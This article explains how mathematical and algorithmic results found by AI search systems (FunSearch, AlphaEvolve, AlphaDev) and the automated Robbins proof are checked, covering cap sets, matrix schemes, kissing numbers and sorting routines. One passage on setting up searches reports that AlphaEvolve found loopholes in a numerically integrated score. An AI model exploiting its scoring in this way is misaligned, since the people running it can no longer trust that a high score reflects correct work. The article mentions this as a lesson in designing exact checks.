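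AlphaEvolve did find a different scheme, however. Moran and colleagues proved that no change of basis makes Kaporin's scheme real, whereas AlphaEvolve's has a rational form, so no change of basis turns one into the other. DeepMind's scheme was new, but a scheme with 48 multiplications was already known. The check can show that a scheme is correct but not who found it first, so anyone who wants to claim a record has to search the literature for the exact specification, including the number system and whether the scheme works on blocks. In this case, the search had to include Russian numerical analysis.

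| Products for 4 × 4 | Scheme | Where it holds | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Strassen's, used twice | any number system | yes |
| 48 | Winograd | where xy = yx | no |
| 46 | Waksman | where xy = yx and 2 has an inverse | no |
| 46 | Rosowski | where xy = yx | no |
| 47 | AlphaTensor | where 1 + 1 = 0 | yes |
| 48 | Kaporin | complex numbers | yes |
| 48 | AlphaEvolve | complex numbers | yes |
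| 48 | Dumas and colleagues | where 2 has an inverse | yes |

### Later searches

A published scheme is also a starting point for other searches. *Flip-graph* methods take a correct scheme and rewrite it step by step. If two products share the factor u, for instance, then

u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w),

where u⊗v⊗w stands for the array with u_i v_j w_k in each cell. Both sides are the same array, so every scheme along the way is correct, and now and then two products merge or one vanishes. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) started from AlphaEvolve's schemes and lowered the count for several other shapes.

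Schemes that pass the same check can also differ in accuracy. The equalities hold in exact arithmetic, but computers usually round, and some schemes magnify the rounding errors more than others. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) searched for the change of basis of their own 48-product scheme that magnifies these errors least. By one standard measure, the error bound for n×n matrices now grows as n^2.335 instead of n^2.628.

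Using 48 products gives an exponent of about 2.792, and using 47 gives about 2.777. Theorists have proved much lower exponents by other methods, and Moran and colleagues cite 2.371339, but such algorithms would be useful only for astronomically large matrices. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) also applies AlphaEvolve to this line of work.

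Nobody knows whether 47 products are enough for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers. Epoch AI lists this as an open problem and reports that few people believe 48 is the minimum. Proving that 48 is the minimum would require ruling out every choice of the 2,256 coefficients in a 47-product method.

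## Checking a constructed object: cap sets, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A short calculation can settle whether a collection of points is a *cap set*, just as it can settle whether a multiplication scheme is correct. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no complete line. Each point is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and points are added position by position modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Three different points form a line if they sum to zero in every position. Any two different points a and b therefore lie on exactly one line, whose third point is −(a + b). In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. The third point on the line through (0,1) and (1,0) is (2,2), which is not in the collection, and the third points for the other five pairs are also outside it.

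A program can check any cap set this way by taking each pair of points, working out the third and looking it up in the collection. A collection of 512 of the 3^8 = 6,561 points in eight dimensions has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. The check also rejects a list that repeats a point. Modulo 3, −(x + x) = x, so the third point for two copies of x is x itself, which is in the collection.

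A collection that passes the check proves that a cap set of its size exists, but mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. Pairing each of those 112 points with each point of a four-point cap set in two dimensions gives a cap set of 448 points in eight dimensions. By 2023, more elaborate combinations had reached 496 points.

### How FunSearch works

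The cap set with 512 points came from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A language model writes short programs, and FunSearch scores them exactly.

1. The user writes a scoring program and a *skeleton*, a fixed program with one part left open. For cap sets the open part is a *priority function*, which takes a point and returns a number. The starting version returns 0 for every point.
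2. The skeleton works out the priority of all 6,561 points and adds the highest-ranked one to an empty set. It then strikes out every point that would complete a line with two points already in the set, and repeats until no points remain. The score is the size of the set.
3. FunSearch picks two of the priority functions it has stored and puts them in a prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1. Below them it adds the first line of version 2, and the language model writes the rest.
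4. Other machines run the new function inside the skeleton. They discard it if it crashes, takes longer than 30 seconds or gives an invalid result, and otherwise store it with its score.
5. The store has ten separate populations, called *islands*. Both functions in a prompt come from the same island, and FunSearch favours high scores and short programs. Every four hours it clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

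The language model was Codey, a Google model for writing code, with no extra training on the problem. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think it makes little use of the problem's context. They see it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain a good idea.

In the full program in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the score is only the number of points in the set. The skeleton keeps lines out of the set by excluding any point that would complete one. A bug in that step could inflate every score in the run, so anyone running a similar search should check the final set with separate code.

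FunSearch searches for programs instead of lists of points because a list of 512 points has 4,096 entries, and most changes to them spoil the set. A few lines of code can describe the same set if it has some structure, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that the solutions to most problems people care about have structure. Wagner (2025), a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *Finding interesting mathematical objects with ML*, where the task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a cycle of length four. Ordinary search usually stops at 160 to 170 lines. The maximum is 175, and only one of about 10^300 networks reaches it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* that this network has a short description as code, while the many worse networks where a search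 gets stuck may have none.

### Reading the 512-point set

Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of 512 points. The program lists the points in the order it chose them, which helped people understand the set. The first 128 points are half of the 2^8 = 256 points without zeros. The next 256 have four non-zero entries, and the last 128 have five.

The priority function showed which half of the points without zeros belong to the set. With the positions numbered 0 to 7, it tests whether position 1 equals position 7, position 2 equals position 6, and position 3 equals position 5. The set contains the points without zeros for which at least two of these equalities hold. The team then worked out rules for the other 384 points and wrote a short program that builds the set directly. The construction resembles the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in six dimensions, with 112 points.

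In *FunSearch*, DeepMind's announcement of the system (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who worked on the project, says of the system's programs, "When I study them, I learn something".

### A better growth rate and a new symmetry

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. If c_n is the largest size in n dimensions, the *capacity* C is the least upper bound of c_n^(1/n) over all n. A single cap set gives a lower bound on C, but a weak one. The new set gives 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181, which is lower than the 112^(1/6) ≈ 2.196 from the Hill cap. Before FunSearch, the best lower bound was 2.2180 and the best upper bound was 2.756.

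The lower bound came from *admissible sets*, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set consists of lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2. Every list has the same number w of non-zero entries, and no two lists have their non-zero entries in exactly the same positions. Any three lists must have a position where their values are 0, 1 and 2, or two zeros and a 1, or two zeros and a 2. A full-size set contains one list for every choice of w positions out of n. For n = 12 and w = 7, that means 792 lists and about 82 million triples to check.

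FunSearch found a full-size set for n = 12 and w = 7, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The team read the priority function and saw that it treats the twelve positions as four groups of three. Rotating the entries within a group doesn't change a list's priority, and the team found the same symmetry in the set itself. Three of five runs found a full-size set, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1 per cent of such sets are.

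The team then searched only for symmetric sets, a far smaller space. They found a full-size set for n = 15 and w = 10 and a partial one for n = 24 and w = 17 with 237,984 lists. The partial set raised the lower bound to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years but acknowledge that the new bound is still far from the upper bound.

The symmetry also makes the largest set much easier to check. Its 237,984 lists form about 2 × 10^15 triples, but because of the symmetry, at most 2,472 generators determine the whole set. The supplement proves that the expanded set is admissible if the generators pass a test on pairs and triples, so the check needs at most about 2.5 billion triples. Anyone who uses the shorter check has to trust that theorem as well as the code.

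### What AlphaEvolve adds

AlphaEvolve, the system behind the 48-product matrix scheme, is FunSearch's successor. FunSearch evolves a single function of ten or twenty lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files with hundreds of lines. It can spend hours scoring a candidate on several machines, and it gives the language model more feedback. It also needs thousands of samples instead of millions, which Davis found the most remarkable improvement.

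Georgiev and colleagues mostly ran AlphaEvolve in *search mode*, where the language model writes programs that search for objects. A call to the model takes far more computation than scoring one object, so if each call produces only one candidate, an ordinary search that tries millions can do better. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and starts from the best construction so far. Its score is that of the best object it finds. Programs that make large changes tend to score best early in a run, and those that fine-tune tend to score best later. The resulting chain of specialised programs is hard to interpret, but people can study the final object.

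In *generalizer mode*, the program has to produce a construction for every size of the problem, and its score is averaged over many sizes. AlphaEvolve used this mode to search for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, with arithmetic modulo a prime p, it found a Kakeya set with (2p³ + 7p² − 1)/8 points for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, the set has 53 of the 125 points, and a program can check that it contains a line in each of the 31 directions.

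The claim for all such primes needs a proof. Another Google system, Deep Think, wrote one. A third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao and Wagner, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, found a better one in several, and fell short in others, which the study also describes. Setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours. Davis reports that in the earlier announcement, which covered more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution for 75 per cent of them and beat it for 13. He complained that DeepMind had published only the statements of those 13.

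The best-known improvement concerns the *kissing number*, the most equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. Two spheres don't overlap if the directions to their centres are at least 60 degrees apart, which means the dot product of the unit vectors in those directions is at most 1/2. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, which gives 175,528 pairs to check. If vectors x and y with whole-number coordinates point to the two centres, a program can check the pair without rounding. The pair passes if x·y ≤ 0 or 4(x·y)² ≤ (x·x)(y·y). For decimal coordinates, Georgiev and colleagues required a total overlap below about 10^−20 and then proved that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

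Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral candidate at Aalto University in Finland, had set the previous record of 592 by studying symmetries. According to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, he also set records of 510 in dimension 10 and 1,932 in dimension 14, and AlphaEvolve beat only his record in dimension 11. Davis doubted that one more sphere mattered much and thought Ganzhinov's approach more likely to be fruitful. AlphaEvolve's 593 has since been beaten too. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) credits 604 to EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents post solutions and build on one another's work, and reports new lower bounds of its own in nineteen dimensions. The proven upper limit in dimension 11 is 868.

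AlphaEvolve also improved a result on difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The aim is to keep the set small, and the usual measure is the square of its size divided by n, where lower is better. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} covers 1 to 6 and has a value of 16/6 ≈ 2.667. The best earlier set had 128 numbers and covered 1 to 6,166, for a value of 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat this on its own, but it reached 2.6390 after the mathematicians gave it code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets.

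Two further problems concern the density of the sum of two random numbers drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval of length 1/2. The first is to make the density's highest point as low as possible, and AlphaEvolve lowered the best known value from 1.50992 to 1.5032. The second is to bring the density as close as possible to a flat block, on a scale where a perfect block scores 1. A quick AlphaEvolve run raised the record from 0.88922 to 0.8962, and Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.901564 with gradient methods. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also turned to gradient methods and reached 0.961.

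Wagner and his co-authors had found 110 points in a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. They were sure that 112 was possible but had not found such a set in months of searching, and AlphaEvolve then found one.

A match with the best known result is harder to interpret than an improvement. The known result may be optimal, as it is for 240 spheres in eight dimensions, or the language model may have seen it in training. AlphaEvolve's Kakeya set in four dimensions is largely the same as a published one. Nobody gave AlphaEvolve that paper, but the construction can't show whether the model had seen it before. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result is a clear sign that a system did not just retrieve its answer. That holds if the best known result is also the best published one, but the scheme with 48 products shows that published work can go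 unnoticed.

Small improvements also need to be reported with all their digits. *GigaEvo* (2025), which presents an open-source system of the same kind, reports a circle packing whose radii add up to 2.636, compared with 2.635 for AlphaEvolve, a difference that rounding alone could explain. On the kissing number in 12 dimensions, GigaEvo matched the known 840 but did not improve on it.

### How much the language model contributes

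FunSearch's designers tested its parts by removing or changing them and then searching for the full-size admissible set for n = 15 and w = 10, which has 3,003 lists. The complete system found the set in two of five runs. It succeeded once when each prompt contained one earlier program instead of two, and never without the skeleton, without the evolutionary loop or with a single island. With only five runs, the difference between two successes and none could be chance, but the average size of the sets also fell, especially without the skeleton or the loop.

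The team also replaced the language model. With StarCoder, an open model, the search never found the full set but still beat the earlier bound on the capacity. Random edits from a hand-written list did much worse, and after more than 50 million programs they were at least 240 lists short. But the random edits did better than the team had expected, so the skeleton and the loop probably account for much of the method's success.

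The team ran 1,024 copies of a SAT solver, the main classical alternative to FunSearch, for at least 50 hours each. The solver found the full-size set for n = 9 and, with extra constraints worked out by mathematicians, the one for n = 11. FunSearch found the set for n = 12 without such constraints. Reproducing FunSearch's run for n = 15 would cost about $800 to $1,400.

In AlphaEvolve, the benefit of a more expensive model depends on the problem. On the density problem with the 1.5032 record, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its tokens cost 15 to 30 times less. Many runs with the cheapest model beat the published bound at a cost of a few dollars. On a harder problem, Nikodym sets, close relatives of Kakeya sets, the cheap model could not produce the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that used both kinds of model did better than runs that used only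 the best model.

Wagner recalls that an expert had spent a week on the same density problem. AlphaEvolve beat the expert's result in half an hour with a method called cubic backtracking. Wagner is sure the expert would have found it eventually, and says standard tools could also have produced AlphaEvolve's packing results with much more effort. Damek Davis later tried many optimisation methods on the problem without improving on 1.5032, which suggests the record was not an easy one. Overall, AlphaEvolve seems more useful for saving human labour than for reaching results that other methods cannot.

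In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four similar systems, not including AlphaEvolve. The runs covered 16 tasks and had 100 steps each. The most common edit was a change to numerical settings, but edits that changed a program's structure, made it faster or brought in an outside library were more likely to raise the score. A language model classified the edits, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample, except for outside libraries. About 30 per cent of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically only six edits away from the starting one.

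These findings weaken the inference from a new record to a new idea, though they don't cast doubt on the objects. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems. A team that wants to credit its system for a record should therefore run simpler searches with the same checker and budget.

### Choices for the person who sets up the search

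A finished result either passes the check or fails it, but FunSearch works best when the score used during the search shows how much better one candidate is than another. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought that finding proofs was out of its reach because it is unclear how to score a partial proof. For the kissing number problem, Georgiev and colleagues added up the overlaps between spheres, so the score could measure progress before any arrangement was valid.

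However, the graded score should not decide what counts as a result. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) presents 841 spheres in 12 dimensions, one more than the old record. It also describes a set of 842 directions, which doesn't count because its largest dot product is 0.5009 and the limit is 0.5.

In the density problems, Georgiev and colleagues used step functions with steps of equal width. The density of the sum is then piecewise linear, so its maximum is at one of finitely many corners and a program can compute it exactly. In an earlier attempt at a related problem, they allowed any function and integrated numerically, and AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scoring.

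A skeleton fixes what people already know, so the language model doesn't have to rewrite routine code. It can also guarantee that every candidate is valid, but it limits what the search can find. FunSearch's cap set skeleton ranks all the points before it builds the set, so the ranking can't respond to the points already chosen. The team tried a ranking that could respond, and it did no better.

Georgiev and colleagues report that experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts did. A single fact in the prompt can improve the results. For Nikodym sets in the plane over a field with q elements, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets of about q² − q log q points. When the prompt mentioned that about q² − q^(3/2) was possible, it began to find sets nearly that small almost at once, and eventually matched the figure. Advice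 also affects the direction of the search. Wagner asked three colleagues to spend 2, 5 and 30 minutes respectively on an arbitrary problem about networks and write down their advice. Each run developed the advice it received into something stronger while keeping its character.

To get programs that worked for many sizes, Georgiev and colleagues showed AlphaEvolve the best earlier solutions only for small cases, and found that this produced more general ideas than showing it everything. They also recommend running related sizes and dimensions together, because a method that works for one is often a good start for another.

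Wagner suggests judging whether a problem suits such a system by asking how likely a thousand eager undergraduates would be to solve it. The students would combine every idea in the literature, whether or not they understood it, and pursue whatever scored well. He expects AlphaEvolve to do well on problems that can be solved this way, and probably to fail on those that need a new idea.

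## Checking a program on every input: AlphaDev's sorting routines

A cap set has a fixed number of pairs to check, but a program has to work on every input. Three 32-bit numbers can take 2^96 combinations of values, about 8 × 10^28, which is far too many to test. But 13 tests are enough to prove that a routine sorts all of them, as long as the routine only copies the numbers and compares them with one another. DeepMind used this fact to check the short sorting routines that its program AlphaDev found in 2023.

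### Why a few orderings are enough

The specification for sorting requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same numbers as the input. Without the second requirement, a routine that always wrote 0, 0, 0 would pass.

A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in a few storage slots called registers. The sorting routines mostly use three kinds of instruction. A *move* copies a number from one place to another. A *compare* sets a flag to show whether one number is less than, equal to or greater than another. A *conditional move* copies a number only if the flag has a particular value. Every register therefore holds a copy of one of the inputs, and the flag depends only on which inputs are larger. The inputs 3, 1, 2 and 900, −5, 40 have the same ordering, so the routine makes the same moves on both and must sort both correctly if it sorts either one.

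One test per ordering is then enough. Three numbers have six orderings in which all differ, six in which exactly two are equal, and one in which all are equal, 13 in total. Four numbers have 75 orderings and five have 541.

The argument fails for a routine that does arithmetic on the numbers or compares them with a constant. For example, a routine that treated numbers above 100 differently could pass every test that used only numbers up to 100. The values must also have a consistent order, which floating-point numbers lack if they include NaN ("not a number"), a value that is not less than, equal to or greater than any other.

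### The zero-one principle

*Sorting networks* can be checked with even fewer inputs. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of *comparators*, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and puts the smaller one first. By the *zero-one principle*, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list. Checking a network therefore takes 8 inputs for three items and 65,536 for 16 items, while 16 items have about 2 × 10^13 orderings even without ties.

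To see why, suppose a network puts some number v ahead of a smaller number u. Replace every input that is at least v with 1 and every other input with 0. A comparator outputs the minimum and maximum of two numbers, and the result is the same whether the replacement happens before or after it. The network therefore outputs a 1 where it had output v and a 0 where it had output u, which puts the 1 ahead of the 0. So a network that fails on some list also fails on a list of zeros and ones.

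Ordinary machine code doesn't have this property, because compare and conditional move are separate instructions, so code can compare one pair of numbers and then move a different pair. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced AlphaDev, gives an example of a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4. That output is in ascending order, so a checker without the second half of the specification would accept it.

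Ties need testing too. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, test their routines only on orderings without ties. They argue that this is enough if the conditional moves respond only to "less" and "greater". It isn't enough in general. Suppose that a routine for three numbers first copies the third number to a spare register s. It compares the first two, and copies the first to s if it is less and the second to s if the first is greater. In the second case it also copies the first number over the second. It then copies s to the first position and finishes with the usual comparators. When the first two numbers differ, s ends up with the smaller one and the routine sorts correctly. When they are equal, neither condition holds and s still contains the third number, so 1, 1, 2 comes out as 1, 2, 2. This routine passes all six tests without ties. (The 11-instruction routine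 that Ullrich and Hack print does handle ties.)

### Earlier searches for short programs

Programs had searched for short code and small networks for decades before AlphaDev. In 1987 Alexia Massalin introduced the *superoptimizer*, which tries sequences of instructions in order of length until one computes the desired function. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023) places AlphaDev in this tradition.

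In 1990 Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks for 16 items together with a changing population of test inputs that were hard for them. His best network had 61 comparators, one more than the best known. In 2014 Michael Codish, Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues proved, partly with a SAT solver, that no network with 24 comparators sorts nine items, so a 25-comparator network from 1964 is as small as possible.

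### The assembly game

AlphaDev extends AlphaZero, and like AlphaTensor it turns the search into a game for one player.

1. The state has two parts, the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs.
2. A move adds one instruction to the end of the program.
3. After each move, the game runs the program on the test inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs. The reward combines this correctness score with a measure of speed, which is either a penalty for each instruction or the running time on real processors.
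4. The game ends after a limited number of moves. A correct, fast program wins.

As in AlphaTensor, a neural network guides the search, but AlphaDev's network predicts correctness and speed separately. This worked much better than a single prediction when the aim was to reduce actual running time. It also meant that AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002 per cent of the programs it generated. Training took up to two days on Google's specialised processors.

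According to the paper's supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues ran each candidate program for three, four or five items on every possible ordering, including those with ties, which gives 13, 75 or 541 inputs. The check is therefore exact. It also needs little compute, because running a 42-instruction program on 541 inputs takes fewer than 23,000 instructions.

Checking a program that sorts eight items would require testing 545,835 orderings, which was too slow for training. The team instead proved a version of the zero-one principle for a restricted class of programs. In this class, whenever a comparison finds two equal values while the program sorts a list of zeros and ones, every conditional move that depends on it must have that same value at both its source and its destination. A program for n items that obeys this rule needs to be tested only on the 2^n lists of zeros and ones, or 256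 lists for eight items. The rule may exclude some correct programs, including the shortest, but any program that obeys it and passes these tests is correct.

Not all of AlphaDev's other routines had such a check. One, which decodes a compact format for whole numbers called VarInt, was shorter than the existing code and about three times as fast. But the reward was based on tests of only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses, and these don't prove that the routine is correct on every input.

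### The swap move

The usual way to sort three items is a network with three comparators. Each comparator takes four instructions (a move that saves a copy, a compare and two conditional moves), and loading and storing the three numbers takes six more, for a total of 18. AlphaDev found a routine with 17. With the numbers A, B and C, it works as follows:

1. Compare B and C, and exchange them if necessary so that B ≤ C.
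2. Compare A and C. The larger is the largest of the three and goes in the last position. Put the smaller, m, in a separate register and leave A where it is.
3. Compare A and B. If A ≤ B, then A is the smallest and B is the middle number. Otherwise B is the smallest and m is the middle number.

Step 3 is correct, although it looks like a bug. The network would compare B with m, the number left over from step 2, whereas AlphaDev's routine compares B with the original A. If A ≤ C, m is A, so the comparisons are the same. If A > C, m is C, and the routine uses A in place of C. Step 1 ensured that B ≤ C, so B is no larger than either of them, and both comparisons give the same result. A and m are already in separate registers, so the routine doesn't need to make another copy, which saves one instruction.

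Steps 2 and 3 depend on step 1, which ensures that B ≤ C. Without it, A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1 would give 2, 3, 2, and the 1 would be lost. Mankowitz and colleagues call computing min(A, B) instead of min(A, B, C) the *swap move*. Their *copy move*, from a routine for eight items, similarly replaces max(B, min(A, C, D)) with max(B, min(A, C)). This is correct because the earlier comparators guarantee that D ≥ min(A, C).

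In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) write that AlphaDev skips a step in a way that "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut", and they compare this with move 37. The evidence for the swap move is much better than the evidence for move 37, because 13 short runs prove that the 17-instruction routine works, even to someone who doesn't see why.

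### Instruction counts and speed

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items uses 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best previous routine. Its routine for five items uses 42 instead of 46, and its routine for four matches the existing 28. The previous routines were sorting networks written as *branchless* code, which runs the same instructions in the same order whatever the input.

The speed gains use a different baseline, the sorting code that was then in libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM compiler project. DeepMind's engineers translated the routines into C++ by hand. For five items they chose a version with 43 instructions because it gave faster C++ code than the one with 42. The supplement reports these reductions in running time for 32-bit unsigned integers:

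| Items | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.2% | 51.0% | 60.2% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 61.0% | 69.7% |
| 16 | 9.1% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| 1,024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | 1.7% | no significant change |

Long lists gain much less because the library splits them into pieces and uses the short routines only on the smallest pieces. For floating-point numbers on the Intel processor, lists of 16 items took 2.1 per cent longer to sort than before, and lists of 262,144 took 1.2 per cent longer.

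Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gains to both the branchless code and the swap move. The branchless code probably accounts for most of them, because it avoids the time a processor loses when it wrongly guesses which instructions follow a branch. Saving one instruction can't explain a gain of 50 to 70 per cent, and the routines for four items also became much faster although AlphaDev saved no instructions there.

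The library's maintainers accepted the new code, which was the first change to the sorting routines in more than a decade. DeepMind estimated that computers call these routines trillions of times a day.

### Matching AlphaDev without learning

Mankowitz and colleagues also ran a conventional random search, which edits a program and usually keeps the changes that improve it. It failed to find the shortest programs from scratch, but when it started from a good sorting network, it matched AlphaDev's program lengths for three, four and five items with less computation. For routines that handle several input lengths and need branches, AlphaDev found faster code than the random search, even when the search had a good starting point.

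Ullrich and Hack went further with an enumerative search that has no learned component. It builds programs one instruction at a time, merges those that have the same effect on every test input, and drops any that have lost one of the numbers. Their fastest version ran on an ordinary computer:

| Items | Enumeration | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 milliseconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
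| 5 | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours |

AlphaDev's code was not public, so the times in the last column come from DeepMind's paper and were measured on very different hardware. For five items, both searches looked at about six million programs, so the difference in time there comes from how long each search spent per program. The fastest enumeration also discards partial programs that look unpromising, which can remove some of the shortest solutions.

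With milder pruning, the search took less than a second to find all 5,602 shortest programs for three items. Ullrich and Hack could then time them all and pick the fastest. They also tried a conventional solver with a looser check, which required programs to sort only some of the orderings of four items. The solver found programs in 23 minutes, but every program it produced before the time limit was wrong.

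Enumeration can also show that no shorter program exists, which AlphaDev's search can't do. After two weeks of computing, Ullrich and Hack concluded that sorting four items takes at least 20 instructions, not counting loads and stores. Adding four loads and four stores gives 28, the same length as AlphaDev's routine. The result covers programs with one spare register and four kinds of instruction. They tested only orderings without ties, but the lower bound still holds, because a program that fails on one of those orderings is wrong however it handles ties.

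The minimum length of a sorting program depends on which instructions are permitted. Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved by brute force that no program for sorting three items has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, answered with two shorter programs, one with 14 instructions that uses a loop and one with 15 that has no branches. The second combines the results of three comparisons into an index and looks up each number's final position in a table. DeepMind's claim was probably right for the instructions AlphaDev could use, since Ullrich and Hack also arrive at 17 once loads and stores are included, but DeepMind's paper stated it for programs in general.

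Neri also wrote a plain C++ routine, which he says is so simple that someone had very likely written it before. Two compilers turned it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, yet in his tests AlphaDev's routine took 6 to 29 per cent longer. The company Mimicry AI reports in *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* that it can sort four numbers with 12 vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once, and that this is 43 to 69 per cent faster than AlphaDev's 28. It also reports a 27-instruction routine for signed numbers that uses no vector instructions. That is one fewer than the minimum of 28 that follows from Ullrich and Hack's bound, so the routine must fall outside their rules. These are the company's own measurements.

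Learning was therefore not necessary for short branchless routines. AlphaDev's advantage was that it started with neither a good program nor the pruning rules that Ullrich and Hack designed for sorting after AlphaDev had shown which lengths were possible. The case for learning is stronger for longer programs with branches, where the conventional random search fell behind and Ullrich and Hack did not test their method.

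## Checking that nothing exists: from the Robbins problem to SAT certificates

A reader who doubts an exhaustive search that found nothing, such as Ullrich and Hack's two-week search for a shorter sorting program, can read the code or run it again. If the program also produces a proof, the reader can check the proof instead. In 1996 a program found a short proof of a statement that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than sixty years. More recent programs write proofs that fill thousands of disks, which no person will read but another program can check line by line.

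### The Robbins problem

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 the American mathematician E. V. Huntington gave three equations from which all its laws follow. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Herbert Robbins conjectured shortly afterwards that a slightly simpler equation could take its place:

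n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

This holds for ordinary true and false, where the left side works out as "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is x. But other collections of objects, including infinite ones, might obey Robbins's three equations and still break some law of Boolean algebra. A single such collection would disprove the conjecture. To prove it, someone had to show that no such collection exists. Robbins and Huntington could not find a proof, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students.

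Around 1980 S. Winker proved that a collection obeying the three equations is Boolean if it contains two elements C and D with C + D = C, or even two with n(C + D) = n(C). It remained to prove that every such collection contains a suitable pair. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that a program called EQP did this on 10 October 1996. William McCune, who had written EQP at Argonne National Laboratory, gave it the Robbins equation and the assumption that n(x + y) never equals n(x), the opposite of what he wanted to prove. EQP derived consequences until it reached a contradiction. In each step it substituted particular expressions for the letters in one equation and used the result to rewrite part of another. The search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory.

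McCune guided the program's search. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes him as saying that it "was not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He made many runs, watched the output and adjusted the search settings, and several searches eventually succeeded. One of them made Winker's weaker condition unnecessary. McCune's *Solution of the Robbins Problem* lists a proof from that search that a pair with C + D = C always exists, and a direct derivation of Huntington's equation.

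The US Department of Energy says that the proof has 15 steps and that people can verify it by hand. McCune had a program check it first, because he regarded any proof found by a program as questionable. EQP could not write out its reasoning in full detail, so he used its proof to guide another of his programs, Otter, to a proof of the same theorem. Otter wrote out every step, and a third program, simple enough for people to read through, confirmed them. McCune checked Winker's lemmas in the same way.

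Checking the proof by hand is possible but laborious, since some of the substitutions are long and hard to follow. *In Memory of William W. McCune (1953–2011)* (2013), the preface to a memorial volume, mentions a version rewritten "for readability and persuasion". The mathematician Louis Kauffman works through the steps in his own notation in *The Robbins problem* (2001). Others have checked the theorem in two proof assistants, which verify every step by computer. Grabowski (2001) used Mizar in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, and Doty (2010) used Isabelle in *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture*. A bug in any one of these programs would not explain why they all accept the theorem.

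The result was a discovery because it was true and new, and mathematicians had wanted it for decades. Its importance is a separate question. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* lists a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones, and the philosopher David Corfield says in a mailing-list exchange headed *Urquhart on Friedman on Urquhart on Corfield* that he doesn't think the problem is important.

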